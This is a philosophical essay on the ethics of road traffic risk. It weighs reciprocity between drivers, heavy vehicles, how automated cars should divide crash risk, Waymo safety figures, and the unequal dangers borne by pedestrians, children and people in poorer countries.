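Anderson and Auffhammer call the choice of vehicle an arms race. Suppose that when two cars of equal weight crash, light or heavy, each driver has a 10 in 1,000 chance of dying. When a heavy car hits a light one, the chance is 7 in 1,000 for the driver of the heavy car and 15 in 1,000 for the other. A heavy car is then safer for its driver whatever the other person drives, because it lowers his risk from 10 to 7 against a light car and from 15 to 10 against a heavy one. But if both drivers switch from light cars to heavy ones, each still faces a risk of 10 in 1,000, and both spend more on their cars and fuel. Anderson and Auffhammer compare this to spectators in a stadium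 who all stand up and see no better than before. They think the wasted spending, more than any rise in total deaths, is the main cost of the arms race.

At the end of the race the two drivers again impose equal risks on each other, so the result passes Fletcher's test. The loss shows up only under the net-gain condition, because each driver now pays more for the same benefit. The IIHS figures also suggest that extra weight adds little safety for buyers of the heaviest vehicles, so those who buy them for protection seem to be mistaken about how much they gain.

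Hansson's argument that drivers exchange permissions can be used to defend heavy cars, since anyone is free to buy one and the owners of small and large cars therefore have the same permission. This answers the complaint that the law favours one of them, but not Fletcher's question, which concerns the risks people actually impose rather than those they are allowed to impose. A permission is also worth little to someone who cannot afford to use it. The philosopher Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, objects that relative safety on the road should not in effect be for sale. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* reports low driver death rates for luxury vehicles and high ones for cheaper models, though it does not adjust the rates for speed or distance travelled.

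Even a driver who can afford a heavier car may have a complaint. If she buys it only because others have, she is paying to regain the safety that their purchases took from her, and she in turn endangers people in smaller cars. The freedom to buy a heavier car restores fairness only among people with similar means who want it for something other than protection from other heavy cars.

### Dividing risk between automated and ordinary cars

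Manufacturers of automated cars can influence in advance who bears the risk. Berkey proposes that, while automated and human-driven cars share the road, manufacturers should program automated cars to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing everyone's risk is such a reason, and reducing the total harm generally is too.

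In one of Berkey's cases, a bus carrying 31 people swerves round an animal on a cliff road and into the path of an automated car. If the car keeps its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 per cent chance of going over the cliff. If the car steers into the rock wall, its one occupant has a 10 per cent chance of dying. A car that always protected its occupant would keep its lane. Berkey thinks it should steer into the wall, but adding up the harm gives the same answer without a principle of fairness, since expected deaths are about 28 if the car keeps its lane and little more than 0.1 if it steers away. He acknowledges that fairness and minimising harm usually agree, because people rarely know beforehand which position they will be in. Fairness matters separately when two programs would cause the same total harm but one of them would put most of it on people in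 ordinary cars. Berkey expects those people to be poorer, at least at first. If everyone had equal access to automated cars, he would let their users claim some priority, since people who kept driving ordinary cars would have chosen to impose more risk.

Berkey also faces the objection that even automated cars that put their occupants first might make everyone safer than they are today, so nobody could complain. He would accept such cars if the only alternative were no automated cars, but he doubts that it is. His doubt depends on what people will buy, and he cites a survey in which most Americans preferred a car that protected its occupants. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, found more willingness to share risk. They asked 1,807 people in Germany to position an automated car between two other vehicles, where a smaller gap meant a higher chance of a fatal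 collision. The middle position was safest for the car's own passenger. On average, participants moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, even when they imagined themselves as the passenger. This gives Berkey some support, although the participants faced no real risk.

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, thinks how risk is divided should depend on who created the danger. He imagines three students racing home from a party who jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can save them only by steering at a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she must not, even though this endangers three people instead of one, because the students' recklessness forced the choice. If a misleading sign had instead sent three marathon runners onto an open road, he thinks she should minimise the harm.

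On Kauppinen's account, a person is liable to bear the danger if she voluntarily did something that she could have known might force a risk on someone, and could have avoided doing it without unreasonable sacrifice. Being liable means that she has no right against bearing the risk, and doesn't imply that she is to blame. The user of a well-maintained automated car is therefore slightly liable when the car fails and must either hit a sunbather or drive into a ravine. Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose by lottery, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering the user and a 1/5 chance of endangering the sunbather. He doesn't derive these fractions, and 4/5 seems high for someone whose liability he calls low.

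Kauppinen's account seems to recommend splitting the danger about equally between two careful drivers, since both chose to drive. It would shift the danger towards a driver who had run a red light, and arguably towards one who had bought a much heavier vehicle than he needed. Kauppinen concedes that present and near-future cars cannot distinguish recklessness from bad luck in the seconds before a crash. His proposed default rule for a car's own user is more usable because it requires no judgment about other people's motives.

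### Would ordinary driving become like drunk driving?

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey argue that driving an ordinary car would become wrong if automated cars were less dangerous to others, as easy to obtain, similar in cost, and as good at getting people where they want to go. They rely on the principle that people must not use a means that imposes a significantly higher risk of death and injury on others when an alternative is equally available and comparable in effectiveness and cost. They think a slightly stronger version, which also requires people to accept modest extra expense or inconvenience, best explains why drunk driving is wrong. A drunk driver could usually wait or find a lift. The pleasure of driving does not excuse the extra risk any more than the pleasure of drinking does, and people who enjoy driving could still use private tracks.

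They measure cost separately for each person, so someone who already owns an ordinary car and cannot afford to replace it may keep driving it. But once the conditions held, they would have the state ban the sale of new ordinary cars for use on public roads.

Reciprocity compares the risks that drivers impose on each other, but this argument compares the risk each driver imposes with the lower risk that driver could easily impose. Two people in ordinary cars would still endanger each other equally, and Bhargava and Berkey would say that both act wrongly, because each could easily impose less. The argument's weak point is the word "significantly". Bhargava and Berkey suggest that an increase of even 5 or 10 per cent counts when it falls on a large population. Drunk driving departs much further from ordinary care, so its wrongness does not establish a threshold that low. Under a 5 per cent threshold,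 many existing choices of vehicle would also be wrong, including a large pickup bought for trips that a car would serve as well.

### What the crash records show

Most of the published evidence on whether automated cars are safer concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. It estimates the reduction in injury crashes at 841, which implies that its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

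Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these figures include collisions that other drivers caused and do not quite measure the risk its cars impose on others. Insurance claims against the company come closer to measuring that risk. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers generally. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the gap.

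The size of the gap depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 7.1 million miles by Kusano and colleagues, which found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. *Do older vehicles affect occupants of all ages equally?* puts American traffic deaths in 2024 at 39,254, and Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles.

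On the roads where Waymo operates, Bhargava and Berkey's safety condition probably holds even when automated cars are compared with good drivers. The human average includes drunk drivers, but if a sober, attentive driver had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate, at 18 per cent of the average, would still be 64 per cent below hers. But this evidence covers one company's taxis in particular cities, and the argument requires automated cars that people everywhere can obtain as easily as ordinary ones.

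### How equal is roughly equal?

Fletcher asks only for "roughly the same degree" of risk and never gives a figure. Some differences between drivers, such as how far they drive, matter less than they appear to. Someone who drives twice as far as her neighbour is twice as likely to meet any given car, which doubles the risk both to its driver and to her. If the two cars and their drivers' habits are alike, the drivers still impose equal risk on each other. Occasional lapses of attention may also even out over the years, since almost everyone has them.

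A heavier vehicle raises the other driver's risk while leaving its own driver's risk unchanged or lower, so the effects of weight do not cancel out in this way. The ratio of 1.2 for heavy SUVs could still pass as rough equality, as it is probably smaller than the difference made by the choice of accident statistics. A ratio of 1.9 is harder to accept, especially for a pickup whose owner rarely carries a load. The driver of a small car may still gain from traffic as a whole, which would meet Hansson's requirement of a benefit. But she can fairly ask why she should bear nearly twice the danger for someone else's preference. Her complaint is weaker against a builder who needs the truck for work.

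Automation could produce a larger ratio than either. If automated cars in general matched Waymo's injury-crash rate, human drivers would have more than five times as many such crashes per mile. Fletcher compares each driver with those who travel in the customary way. Once most people rode in automated cars, a sober person driving an ordinary car exactly as she does now would exceed that standard by more than the pickup exceeds the car today.

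## People outside the car: pedestrians, cyclists, children and those who never drive

The driver of a heavy pickup puts the driver of a small car at greater risk than she puts him, but the risk runs both ways, and she is free to buy a pickup herself. A pedestrian endangers hardly anyone in a vehicle, and if she never drives, she will not impose a comparable risk on others later. So far, the argument from exchanged risk covers only the risks drivers impose on one another. Unless it also covers people outside the car, a large part of the danger that drivers create still lacks a justification.

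### Who dies on the roads

About 1.16 million people died on the world's roads in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). More than half of them were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and road injury is the leading cause of death among people aged 5 to 29. The death rate per head has fallen by 21 per cent since 2011, but the number of deaths has fallen by only 9 per cent, according to *WHO new data*, from the road-safety charity iRAP. *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023* (van der Lubbe and colleagues, reported by HealthDay, 2026) estimates a higher total of 1.34 million for 2023. Fortune (2026) notes that some countries lack complete records, so the totals were bound to differ somewhat.

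In WHO's previous global report, pedestrians made up 23 per cent of deaths (274,000 people), cyclists 6 per cent (71,000), riders of two- and three-wheeled motor vehicles 21 per cent, and car occupants 30 per cent, according to *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. The traffic researcher Evans (2008) wrote in *Death in Traffic* that most victims worldwide are pedestrians, a share well above WHO's 23 per cent.

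In the newer release, motorcyclists account for nearly a third of deaths, after the number of motorcycles more than tripled between 2011 and 2025. A motorcyclist has little protection but can still kill a pedestrian, so the half of victims who were not in a car includes people who posed a danger to others. Pedestrians and cyclists, who account for 29 per cent of deaths, or about 345,000 a year, come closer to posing no such danger. Even this figure includes people who drove on other days, because the breakdown records only how people were travelling when they died.

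Poorer countries have a larger share of the world's road deaths than of its vehicles. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) attributes 92 per cent of deaths to low- and middle-income countries, which have around 60 per cent of the vehicles. In DevelopmentAid's *Road safety and traffic accidents*, high-income countries have 16 per cent of the world's people, 28 per cent of its vehicles and 8 per cent of its road deaths, while low-income countries have 9 per cent of the people, under 1 per cent of the vehicles and 13 per cent of the deaths. On these figures, low-income countries have about three times as many road deaths per person as high-income countries and more than 45 times as many per vehicle. ETSC's *Despite notable progress, WHO says road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023) also gives a threefold difference in the risk of death per person. The gap has been widening. Over roughly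 the decade to 2021, deaths fell by 36 per cent in WHO's European region and rose by 17 per cent in its African region.

Similar differences exist within rich cities. The philosopher Daniel Guillery cites figures from Transport for London in *Why Egalitarian Philosophers (and the Rest of Us) Should Be More Concerned About Roads*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). The figures show that people from the most deprived 30 per cent of areas are nearly twice as likely to become road casualties as people from the least deprived 30 per cent. This holds wherever in London they travel, so dangerous streets near their homes cannot be the whole explanation. The figures do not separate pedestrians from other casualties.

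Walking is more dangerous than driving, but the size of the gap depends on whether deaths are compared by distance or by number of journeys. Mullen, Tight and colleagues (2014), in *Knowing their place on the roads*, use figures for Great Britain in 2012, when 38 pedestrians, 38 cyclists and 3 car occupants died per billion miles travelled by each group. By distance, walking was nearly thirteen times as dangerous as driving. By number of journeys, the gap is much smaller. Pedestrians made 22 per cent of journeys and suffered 420 deaths, while people in cars and vans made 64 per cent and suffered 834. That is 19 deaths per percentage point of journeys for pedestrians and 13 for people in cars and vans, compared with 59 for cyclists.

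Mullen and colleagues prefer to measure risk by distance, because a count of journeys treats a walk to the shops as equal to a drive across the country. They concede that distance is also biased, since it gives more weight to the safety of people lucky enough to live near their family and work. They reject time because it would make the risk vary with speed even where speed doesn't create the danger. Davis and Obree (2020), in *Equality of restraint*, consider time more accurate, especially for walking and cycling. If people walk at 3 miles an hour and drive at an average of 25, the British figures convert to 114 deaths per billion hours on foot and 75 per billion hours in a car. Walkers do worse on all three measures, but their risk is about thirteen times that of people in cars when measured by distance and only one and a half times when measured by time.

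### How a collision divides the harm

These figures describe the risk that people bear. Reciprocity also depends on the risk they impose, which mechanics largely determines. The momentum rule for two colliding cars also gives a rough estimate for a 3,000-pound car that hits a stationary 160-pound pedestrian at 30 miles per hour. Her speed changes by about 28.5 miles per hour and the car's by about 1.5. She may well die, while the driver would hardly be hurt even without the car's protection.

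A pedestrian can cause the death of someone in a car, usually by making the driver swerve or brake, but the energy that kills comes from the vehicles. Davis and Obree make the same point about both pedestrians and cyclists, who move with too little energy to threaten others much.

Evans calls the difference between pedestrians and vehicles the "truly great incompatibility" on the road. He also claims that a vehicle's type, mass and size make little difference to a pedestrian once it has hit her. The calculation supports him on mass. Even a 3,000-pound car weighs almost twenty times as much as she does, so doubling its weight to 6,000 pounds would raise her change in speed only from 28.5 to 29.2 miles per hour. Extra weight does much more harm to people in smaller cars.

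The calculation does not support his claim about shape, because it leaves out where the vehicle strikes. A low, sloping bonnet tends to hit an adult's legs and throw her onto it. A tall, blunt front can hit her in the chest and push her down in front of the wheels, and it may hit a small child in the head. It also hides a child standing close to it. To judge whether a large pickup is worse for pedestrians, it therefore makes sense to look at the height and shape of its front rather than its weight. Newer SUVs are less deadly to people in cars because their energy-absorbing structures sit lower, but that change does not by itself lower the bonnet.

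A car's speed matters far more than its weight to a pedestrian it hits. According to WHO, the risk of death for a pedestrian hit by the front of a car rises 4.5 times between 50 and 65 kilometres per hour, although the car's energy rises only about 1.7 times. A driver who goes 15 kilometres per hour faster can thus endanger a pedestrian much more than one who buys a car twice as heavy.

### Seven drivers and three walkers

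The ten people in the earlier example all drove, and each imposed a 1 in a million chance of death per year on each of the others. Suppose three of them now walk instead. The seven drivers still impose 1 in a million on one another, but each imposes 3 in a million on each walker, who has no car to protect her and imposes no risk on anyone.

Each walker then bears a risk of 3 in a million a year from each of the seven drivers, or 21 in total, and imposes none. Each driver bears 1 in a million from each of the six other drivers, or 6 in total, and imposes 6 on those drivers and 9 on the three walkers, or 15 in total. In a closed group, the risk imposed must equal the risk borne. Here the seven drivers impose 105 in total, of which drivers bear 42 and walkers bear 63.

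Of the 15 in a million risk that a driver imposes, 9 in a million, or 60 per cent, falls on people who impose no risk on him. The other 6 falls on other drivers, who impose 6 on him in return, so a driver who looks only at them may sincerely believe that the exchange is fair. Under Fletcher's test, an injured walker could recover damages because she imposes no risk. The result under Hansson's criterion is less certain, because she may benefit from traffic in other ways. But those benefits do not include permission to drive, which is what Hansson's drivers exchanged.

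The figure of 3 in a million depends on how fast the drivers go. If they slowed down enough to make each collision with a walker 4.5 times less likely to kill her, and nothing else changed, the figure would fall to about 0.7. Each walker would then bear a little under 5, and each driver would impose 8 and bear 6. The exchange would still be one-sided, but much less so. The premise that traffic rules keep the risks low and similar therefore depends heavily on the speed limits where people walk.

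### Taking turns

Most adults in rich countries are sometimes in a car and sometimes on foot. For this reason, Kenneth Simons, in his Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book, doubts that we can sharply separate the people who impose risks from those who suffer them. Perhaps, then, we should compare the risks each person imposes and bears over a lifetime. Charles Fried's view that risks at different times can offset one another would allow this.

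If all ten people take equal turns, so that each spends 30 per cent of her life walking and 70 per cent driving, each imposes as much risk as she bears. On average, she imposes 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 in a million a year and bears 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 21 = 10.5. This is a good reply for people who really do alternate, since a motorist who complains about the cars at a crossing also drives through crossings herself.

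It fails for a non-driver. If one of the ten always walks and the other nine take turns driving and walking, seven people are still driving and three walking at any moment, but each of the nine now walks only two-ninths of the time. The table gives chances of death per million per year.

| Person | Imposes | Bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each of ten people who take equal turns | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| The one who never drives | 0 | 21 |
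| Each of the nine who share the other places | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Each of the nine has a surplus of about 2.3 in a million, which he would hardly notice. Together these surpluses add up to the 21 in a million that the non-driver bears each year. Over fifty years her risk comes to 1,050 in a million, or about 1 in 950, and she gets no turn at driving in return. The group average would not show her greater risk, because it is 10.5 in a million in every version of the example.

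Some people don't drive because they cannot afford a car or because a disability prevents them. If they also live where casualty rates are highest, as the London figures suggest, turn-taking works best for those who already have the most protection. Someone who could easily drive but prefers not to lowers everyone else's risk. Although she might seem to have chosen to forgo her turn, it would be odd if she lost her grounds for complaint by being less dangerous than her neighbours.

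Childhood is a harder case for the reply, because nearly everyone waits for a turn to drive. If everybody walked for the first 24 years of an 80-year life (30 per cent of it) and drove for the rest, everyone would have the same prospects at birth, and the risks each person would impose and bear would be almost exactly equal. But each person would face a 504-in-a-million risk of being killed before imposing any risk on others, so about one in 2,000 would be killed as a pedestrian without ever having driven.

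A defender can answer that this is true of any fair gamble. When one of the original ten drivers dies, his harm is also unequal, although his chances were not. This answer has some force ex ante, as a reason to think that the practice does not single anyone out. But the driver who died had been using his permission to endanger others, while the child had only been exposed to the danger. Fletcher wants the comparison of risks to decide who pays after an injury, and the child had not imposed as much risk on the driver who killed her as he had imposed on her.

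The lifetime account also assumes that traffic stays roughly the same for decades. A girl who grows up among human drivers and reaches adulthood when most cars drive themselves will have borne the risks of the old system without imposing them on others. People who are old now may instead have imposed more risk than they bore.

### Pedestrians who cause crashes

Pedestrians sometimes step into the road without looking, and a driver who swerves to avoid one may die. It is therefore inaccurate to assume that walkers impose no risk in the example, but correcting this makes little difference. Suppose that each walker imposes a risk of 0.1 in a million on each driver. She then imposes 0.7 in a million in total and bears 21 in a million, thirty times as much. To impose as much risk on a driver as he imposes on her, she would have to impose 3 in a million, three times as much as another driver does.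 No plausible amount of carelessness would produce that figure, because a collision harms her far more than it harms him.

The reply also confuses causing a crash with imposing risk on others. A careless pedestrian can cause a crash while mostly endangering herself. Her carelessness may reduce her claim against the driver who hits her, and on Kauppinen's account it may make her liable to bear the danger. But her conduct on one occasion does not give drivers a general licence to endanger people who walk with ordinary care.

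Even calling a victim careless requires some caution. Mullen and colleagues ask how a reasonable person would behave while exercising an entitlement to travel, and they note that bad conditions cause some risky behaviour. A busy road without an adequate crossing cuts a walking route in two, as does a footpath full of parked cars. British highway engineers have recorded people crossing the open road because they find the underpass intimidating, which may or may not be reasonable, depending on the underpass. Mullen and colleagues want a high standard of proof before anyone discounts an injury as the victim's own fault, because protecting life is among a society's most important obligations. In fairness to drivers, they add that a walker who gets round an obstacle by putting others in greater danger has no defence.

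### Drivers and walkers as separate communities

Fletcher compares risks within a community of risk, and one might say that walkers form one community and drivers another. Walkers impose almost no risk on each other, and drivers impose about equal risks on each other, so each group seems to satisfy the principle.

But this covers only the risks that stay inside each group. The seven drivers also impose the 63 in a million on the three walkers, and a rule that excuses risks within a community cannot excuse risks imposed on people outside it. Fletcher recognised this when he listed motoring among the activities that are nonreciprocal towards bystanders. If the defender instead merges the groups into one community of road users, a driver again imposes 15 in a million and bears 6, while a walker imposes 0 and bears 21, so redrawing the boundary does not help him. Separating the communities would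 answer the objection only if walkers and cars used physically different routes, and even then people would have to cross.

John Oberdiek, whose book Simons reviews in Jotwell, thinks that even people who take no part in a particular risky practice still impose risks of some kind and benefit from being free to do so. He argues that even an Amish farmer who rejects all modern transport could not reasonably reject a general principle permitting activities with a similar combination of risk and benefit. Simons finds this promising but worries that it brings back the adding up of gains and losses across different people, which Oberdiek criticises elsewhere.

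Another difficulty is that the farmer may well accept that some risks of this size are permissible, as long as he may impose them too, without actually imposing them. If his horses and stoves expose his neighbours to a risk of 2 in a million while their cars expose him to 21 in a million, he has agreed to a principle under which he fares badly. The reply also does very little to justify the risk to a six-year-old, who doesn't run a farm or light a stove.

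### Children

Children differ from adult non-drivers in three ways. They are not allowed to drive, so nobody can offer them the exchange of risk. They cannot give valid consent, which matters if consent is what makes traffic acceptable. They are also worse at protecting themselves, because they misjudge how fast vehicles are moving, as psychologists reported in the early 1980s. Mullen and colleagues conclude that one should expect less care from a child than from an adult. They also reject the response that the child's parents should have watched her. Even if a parent did fail, that does not justify a society in caring less about the child.

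Evans wrote that more than a thousand children aged eight or younger die in traffic each year in the United States. He complained that people ignore these children in heated debates about drivers' rights to speed or to avoid cameras. Some of the children are passengers. A parent who drives her daughter to school chooses the risk on the girl's behalf and can weigh it against a benefit to the girl, but a stranger who drives past a child on the pavement makes no such judgment for that child.

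In low- and middle-income countries, the road death rate among people under 20 fell from 14.84 to 9.65 per 100,000 between 1990 and 2023, according to *Trends in the burden of road traffic injuries among children and adolescents*. The overall burden of injury, which counts years of healthy life lost, fell by only about 0.9 per cent a year in the poorest of these countries.

The death rate among children on the roads can fall because roads have become safer or because children have stopped using them. Davis and Obree argue that in Britain children have withdrawn from the roads on a large scale. They trace the finding to *One False Move*, a 1990 study by Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg, which showed how far parents had restricted their children's freedom to go about alone. Many later studies in rich countries have found a similar loss of freedom and attributed it largely to fear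 of traffic. In British surveys, motor traffic is parents' greatest worry about the journey to school. Some parents respond by driving their children, which puts more cars outside the school and gives other parents more reason to drive.

Cycling has declined comparably among people of all ages. Davis and Obree put the distance cycled in Great Britain at more than 23 billion kilometres in 1949 and 5.3 billion in 2019. Fear may not explain all of the decline, since cars also became affordable and are often more convenient. But the decline was not inevitable, since people in the Netherlands make over a quarter of their trips by bicycle and have a lower death rate per kilometre cycled than people elsewhere in Europe or in the United States.

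Any test that counts only the chance of death overlooks people who stop walking out of fear. Suppose the three walkers in the example are frightened into staying at home. They now bear and impose 0, while each driver bears and imposes 6. Pairwise and overall balance both hold, and deaths have fallen by 60 per cent. By Fletcher's measure the drivers have achieved perfect reciprocity, even though they did so by frightening everyone else off the street.

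One could repair the test by asking what risk a person would bear if she moved about as freely as drivers do. Davis and Obree reach a similar result by drawing on the eighteenth-century political writer Edmund Burke, who held that liberty depends on an "equality of restraint", meaning that laws and institutions must stop one person's freedom from encroaching on another's. Davis and Obree conclude that road safety includes freedom from fear, and that governments should reduce danger at its source instead of relying on people to keep out of its way.

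Oberdiek's theory of why risk can be wrong fits this case unusually well. He argues that a risk can diminish a person's autonomy even if it never harms her, just as a trap removes the option of stepping where it lies. Simons objects that this misses what is bad about many risks. A surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient exposes her to a grave risk of death without making any particular choice of hers more dangerous. Traffic near a school may kill a child, and it also removes places she could otherwise go by herself. Hurd would say that a child whom no car ever hits has suffered no wrong, but a child who is not allowed to cross the road to visit a friend has lost something whether or not a car would have hit her.

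### Equal concern for people who walk and cycle

Mullen and colleagues start from the idea that each person matters equally, so public policy should show equal concern for each, rather than from an exchange between individuals. Following Ronald Dworkin, they distinguish equal concern from identical treatment. If one child is dying of a disease that only makes her brother uncomfortable, a parent who tosses a coin to decide who gets the last dose of medicine treats them identically but does not show them equal concern.

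A society that applies equal concern to transport should minimise deaths while avoiding inequalities in life-threatening risk, and it should make sure that everyone has some effective means of travel. Neither priority outranks the other. Together they rule out a right to drive anywhere at any speed, and also a ban on all vehicles, since people need transport to reach food, work and hospitals. It would also be unacceptable to equalise risk only by making drivers less safe.

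This answers some questions that reciprocity leaves open. Mullen and colleagues argue that the health benefits of exercise don't compensate a cyclist for the danger, because a person with a car can have the exercise without the danger, for instance by taking her bicycle to a quiet track, while someone who depends on cycling for transport cannot. They also respond to the view that people who choose a dangerous way of travelling should accept the consequences. If walking and cycling reduce pollution, which kills people, society has a reason to want more of both. But it cannot fairly expect individuals to contribute by running a much higher risk than drivers do, so it must first make the streets safer.

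The same reasoning supports lower speeds, restrictions on cars and charges for using them. A driver could object that these measures deny her access to travel, but Mullen and colleagues think the objection succeeds only if she has no workable alternative, for instance because she cannot walk or cycle or the distances are too great. Anyone who objects that the measures would damage the economy has to show that the damage would cause greater inequalities than the measures prevent.

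Their account gives the right result for the three walkers, who bear a risk of 21 in a million while the drivers bear 6. It also avoids the problem of the people who stay at home, because they would no longer have an effective means of travel. But it has no way of deciding between its two priorities when they conflict. A limit of 20 miles per hour might save a few lives but make a long bus journey to work noticeably longer for thousands of people with no car. Because the priorities are "non-hierarchical", they can't be used to choose the limit. The account is also concerned mainly with the risk people bear and the opportunities they have, and less with who creates the danger, so it is more useful to a transport department than to a driver who wants to know what she owes to the person at the crossing.

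### Where few people can drive

The exchange hardly exists in the countries where most road deaths occur. Henok Girma Abebe, a philosopher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues this for Ethiopia in *The morality of driving Personal motor vehicles in Ethiopia*. He cites a rate of 2.2 cars per 1,000 people in 2016 and a forecast of just under 5 by 2035. Second-hand cars there typically cost more than $20,000. He suggests that philosophers who treat driving as a model of acceptable risk mostly live in countries where the majority can afford to drive.

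Pedestrians accounted for about a third of recorded road deaths in Ethiopia in 2018, and for 80 per cent in Addis Ababa, the capital. The national record lists 4,597 deaths for that year, more than twice as many as in 2007, and the true number could be six times higher, according to WHO estimates. Many people cannot avoid the traffic. Tens of thousands of street vendors in the capital, for example, work beside fast-moving vehicles. Children are among those most affected. A study of 1,019 accidents involving children in Addis Ababa between 2010 and 2014 found 125 deaths and 510 severe injuries.

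When cars are rare in the ten-person example, with one person driving and nine walking, the driver imposes a total risk of 27 in a million and bears none, while each walker bears 3 in a million. Each walker is much safer than when seven people drove, but nobody exchanges any risk with the driver, so low risk does not make the exchange fair. Walkers in Ethiopia do not even have low risk, because new asphalt roads encourage speed and many of the vehicles are old.

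Abebe applies Hansson's three roles to this situation and finds many who decide and benefit without being exposed to the risk, including importers, governments that tax cars, and foreign exporters. The European Union, Japan and the United States exported 14 million used cars and other light vehicles between 2015 and 2018, mainly to developing countries. Of 35,000 vehicles sent from the Netherlands to West Africa in 2017 and 2018, most had no valid roadworthiness certificate. Abebe also associates buses with about 35 per cent of road deaths, compared with about 23 per cent for passenger cars. Many people who will never own a car depend on buses, so part of the risk to pedestrians comes from a service that other pedestrians use.

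Abebe concludes that driving in such a country is unjust, but he does not call for a ban, because people also have claims to mobility, work and development. He turns instead to residual obligations, an idea he takes from Hansson and Martin Peterson. A person or government that overrides one obligation to meet another has further duties as a result, just as an overridden right still supports claims in Hansson's account of risk.

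For traffic, Abebe lists five such duties: to improve the road system, compensate the injured fairly, communicate with the people the risk affects, seek knowledge about the danger and how to reduce it, and change attitudes. On Abebe's view, pedestrians have a right against the risk, and the authorities have already decided to let others endanger them. The authorities therefore owe pedestrians safer crossings, rather than providing them as a favour.

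It is hard to say when these duties are strong enough to make the practice acceptable. A government could hold a consultation, commission a study and pay small sums to bereaved families while leaving the roads as they are. A duty to improve the roads is more substantial, because someone can check whether the improvements have reduced deaths. Most of these duties also fall on ministers, road builders, importers and others who have the most power over the system and the most to gain from it. They offer less guidance to the owner of one old car in Addis Ababa, who may have bought it because the buses are bad and still has to decide whether to drive it to work.

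## Whether a practice that benefits everyone justifies each journey

Most pedestrians in Addis Ababa do not exchange risks with drivers, and neither do people in richer countries who never drive. A defender of driving can concede this but argue that road traffic still benefits these people, since they ride buses and eat food that lorries deliver. The philosopher Jonathan Quong makes this argument in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), a book about when people may use force to protect themselves.

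### Quong's three conditions

Quong holds that careful driving is permissible because the general practice meets three conditions. Its risks do not fall disproportionately on some groups, the harm it causes is a side effect, and the risk is acceptable given the benefits everyone gets. People without cars benefit because friends, relatives and bus drivers take them places, trucks bring their goods, and the economy they live in depends on driving. Quong thinks everyone benefits roughly equally, at least in industrialised societies.

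Ordinary driving easily meets the condition about side effects. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wants the risk itself, and someone who stabs an attacker uses the harm to stay alive. A driver going to the cinema doesn't want to put pedestrians at risk, and the risk to them doesn't help him get there.

The condition about groups is harder to meet, because walking is more dangerous than driving. In the example of seven drivers and three walkers, the walkers bear 60 per cent of the risk. Traffic in London seems to fail the condition even if Quong means social groups rather than ways of travelling, because road casualties there fall more heavily on people from deprived areas.

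However, Quong's condition concerns only the risk people bear, so slower traffic could satisfy it. If the seven drivers slowed down enough, each walker would bear slightly less risk than each driver. The condition would then hold, though Fletcher would still call the risks nonreciprocal because the walkers impose none. Quong's argument therefore supports traffic that moves slowly where people walk better than it supports most traffic today.

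The claim that everyone benefits roughly equally holds only if the shared benefits of traffic are much larger than the private ones, because a driver gets the same buses and deliveries as everyone else and also has his car. Those shared benefits come mainly from buses, lorries and ambulances. Suppose that one of the seven drivers runs the local bus and delivery service, while the other six drive for their own convenience. Each walker then bears a risk of 3 in a million from the first driver and 18 in a million from the others. She may be much better off than in a world without vehicles, but hardly any of her gain comes from the six drivers who create six-sevenths of her risk.

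In real traffic the division is less clear, because some of the six may be driving to work at the shop or hospital she uses. But a trip to the cinema does little for her beyond helping to keep the cinema open. She probably gains from traffic compared with having no vehicles at all, but she may well lose compared with living in a town that keeps its buses and deliveries and has fewer private cars.

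### The conscientious driver

Quong needs the argument for a case devised by Jeff McMahan, another philosopher of self-defence. A driver who always maintains his car and drives carefully is on his way to the cinema when a freak accident sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian. She will die unless she destroys the car with a grenade, which will kill the driver. Neither of them has done anything blameworthy.

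Philosophers ask whether the driver is liable to defensive harm, meaning that the pedestrian would not wrong the driver by killing him in self-defense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* describes a broader view, on which a person is liable to a harm if he has a duty to bear it, however that duty arose.

McMahan thinks the driver is liable because he knew that driving carries a very small risk of killing an innocent person, and he voluntarily set "a couple of tons of steel" in motion for his own ends. The driver is not to blame, but unlike the pedestrian, he is responsible for the threat. Since one of them must suffer, McMahan thinks it fairer for the harm to fall on the person whose choice created the danger.

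Quong thinks the driver is not liable. On his account, people become liable when they treat others as if they lacked rights that they in fact have. He contrasts the driver with a man who stabs a harmless visitor after mistaking him for his twin, an escaped killer. The attacker has excellent evidence and is not to blame, but his attack would be justified only if the visitor had lost his right not to be killed. The driver does not assume that anyone has lost a right. The reasons that make driving permissible already take the pedestrian's claims into account, so she has no right that he stay at home, and he does not treat her as lacking any right she has.

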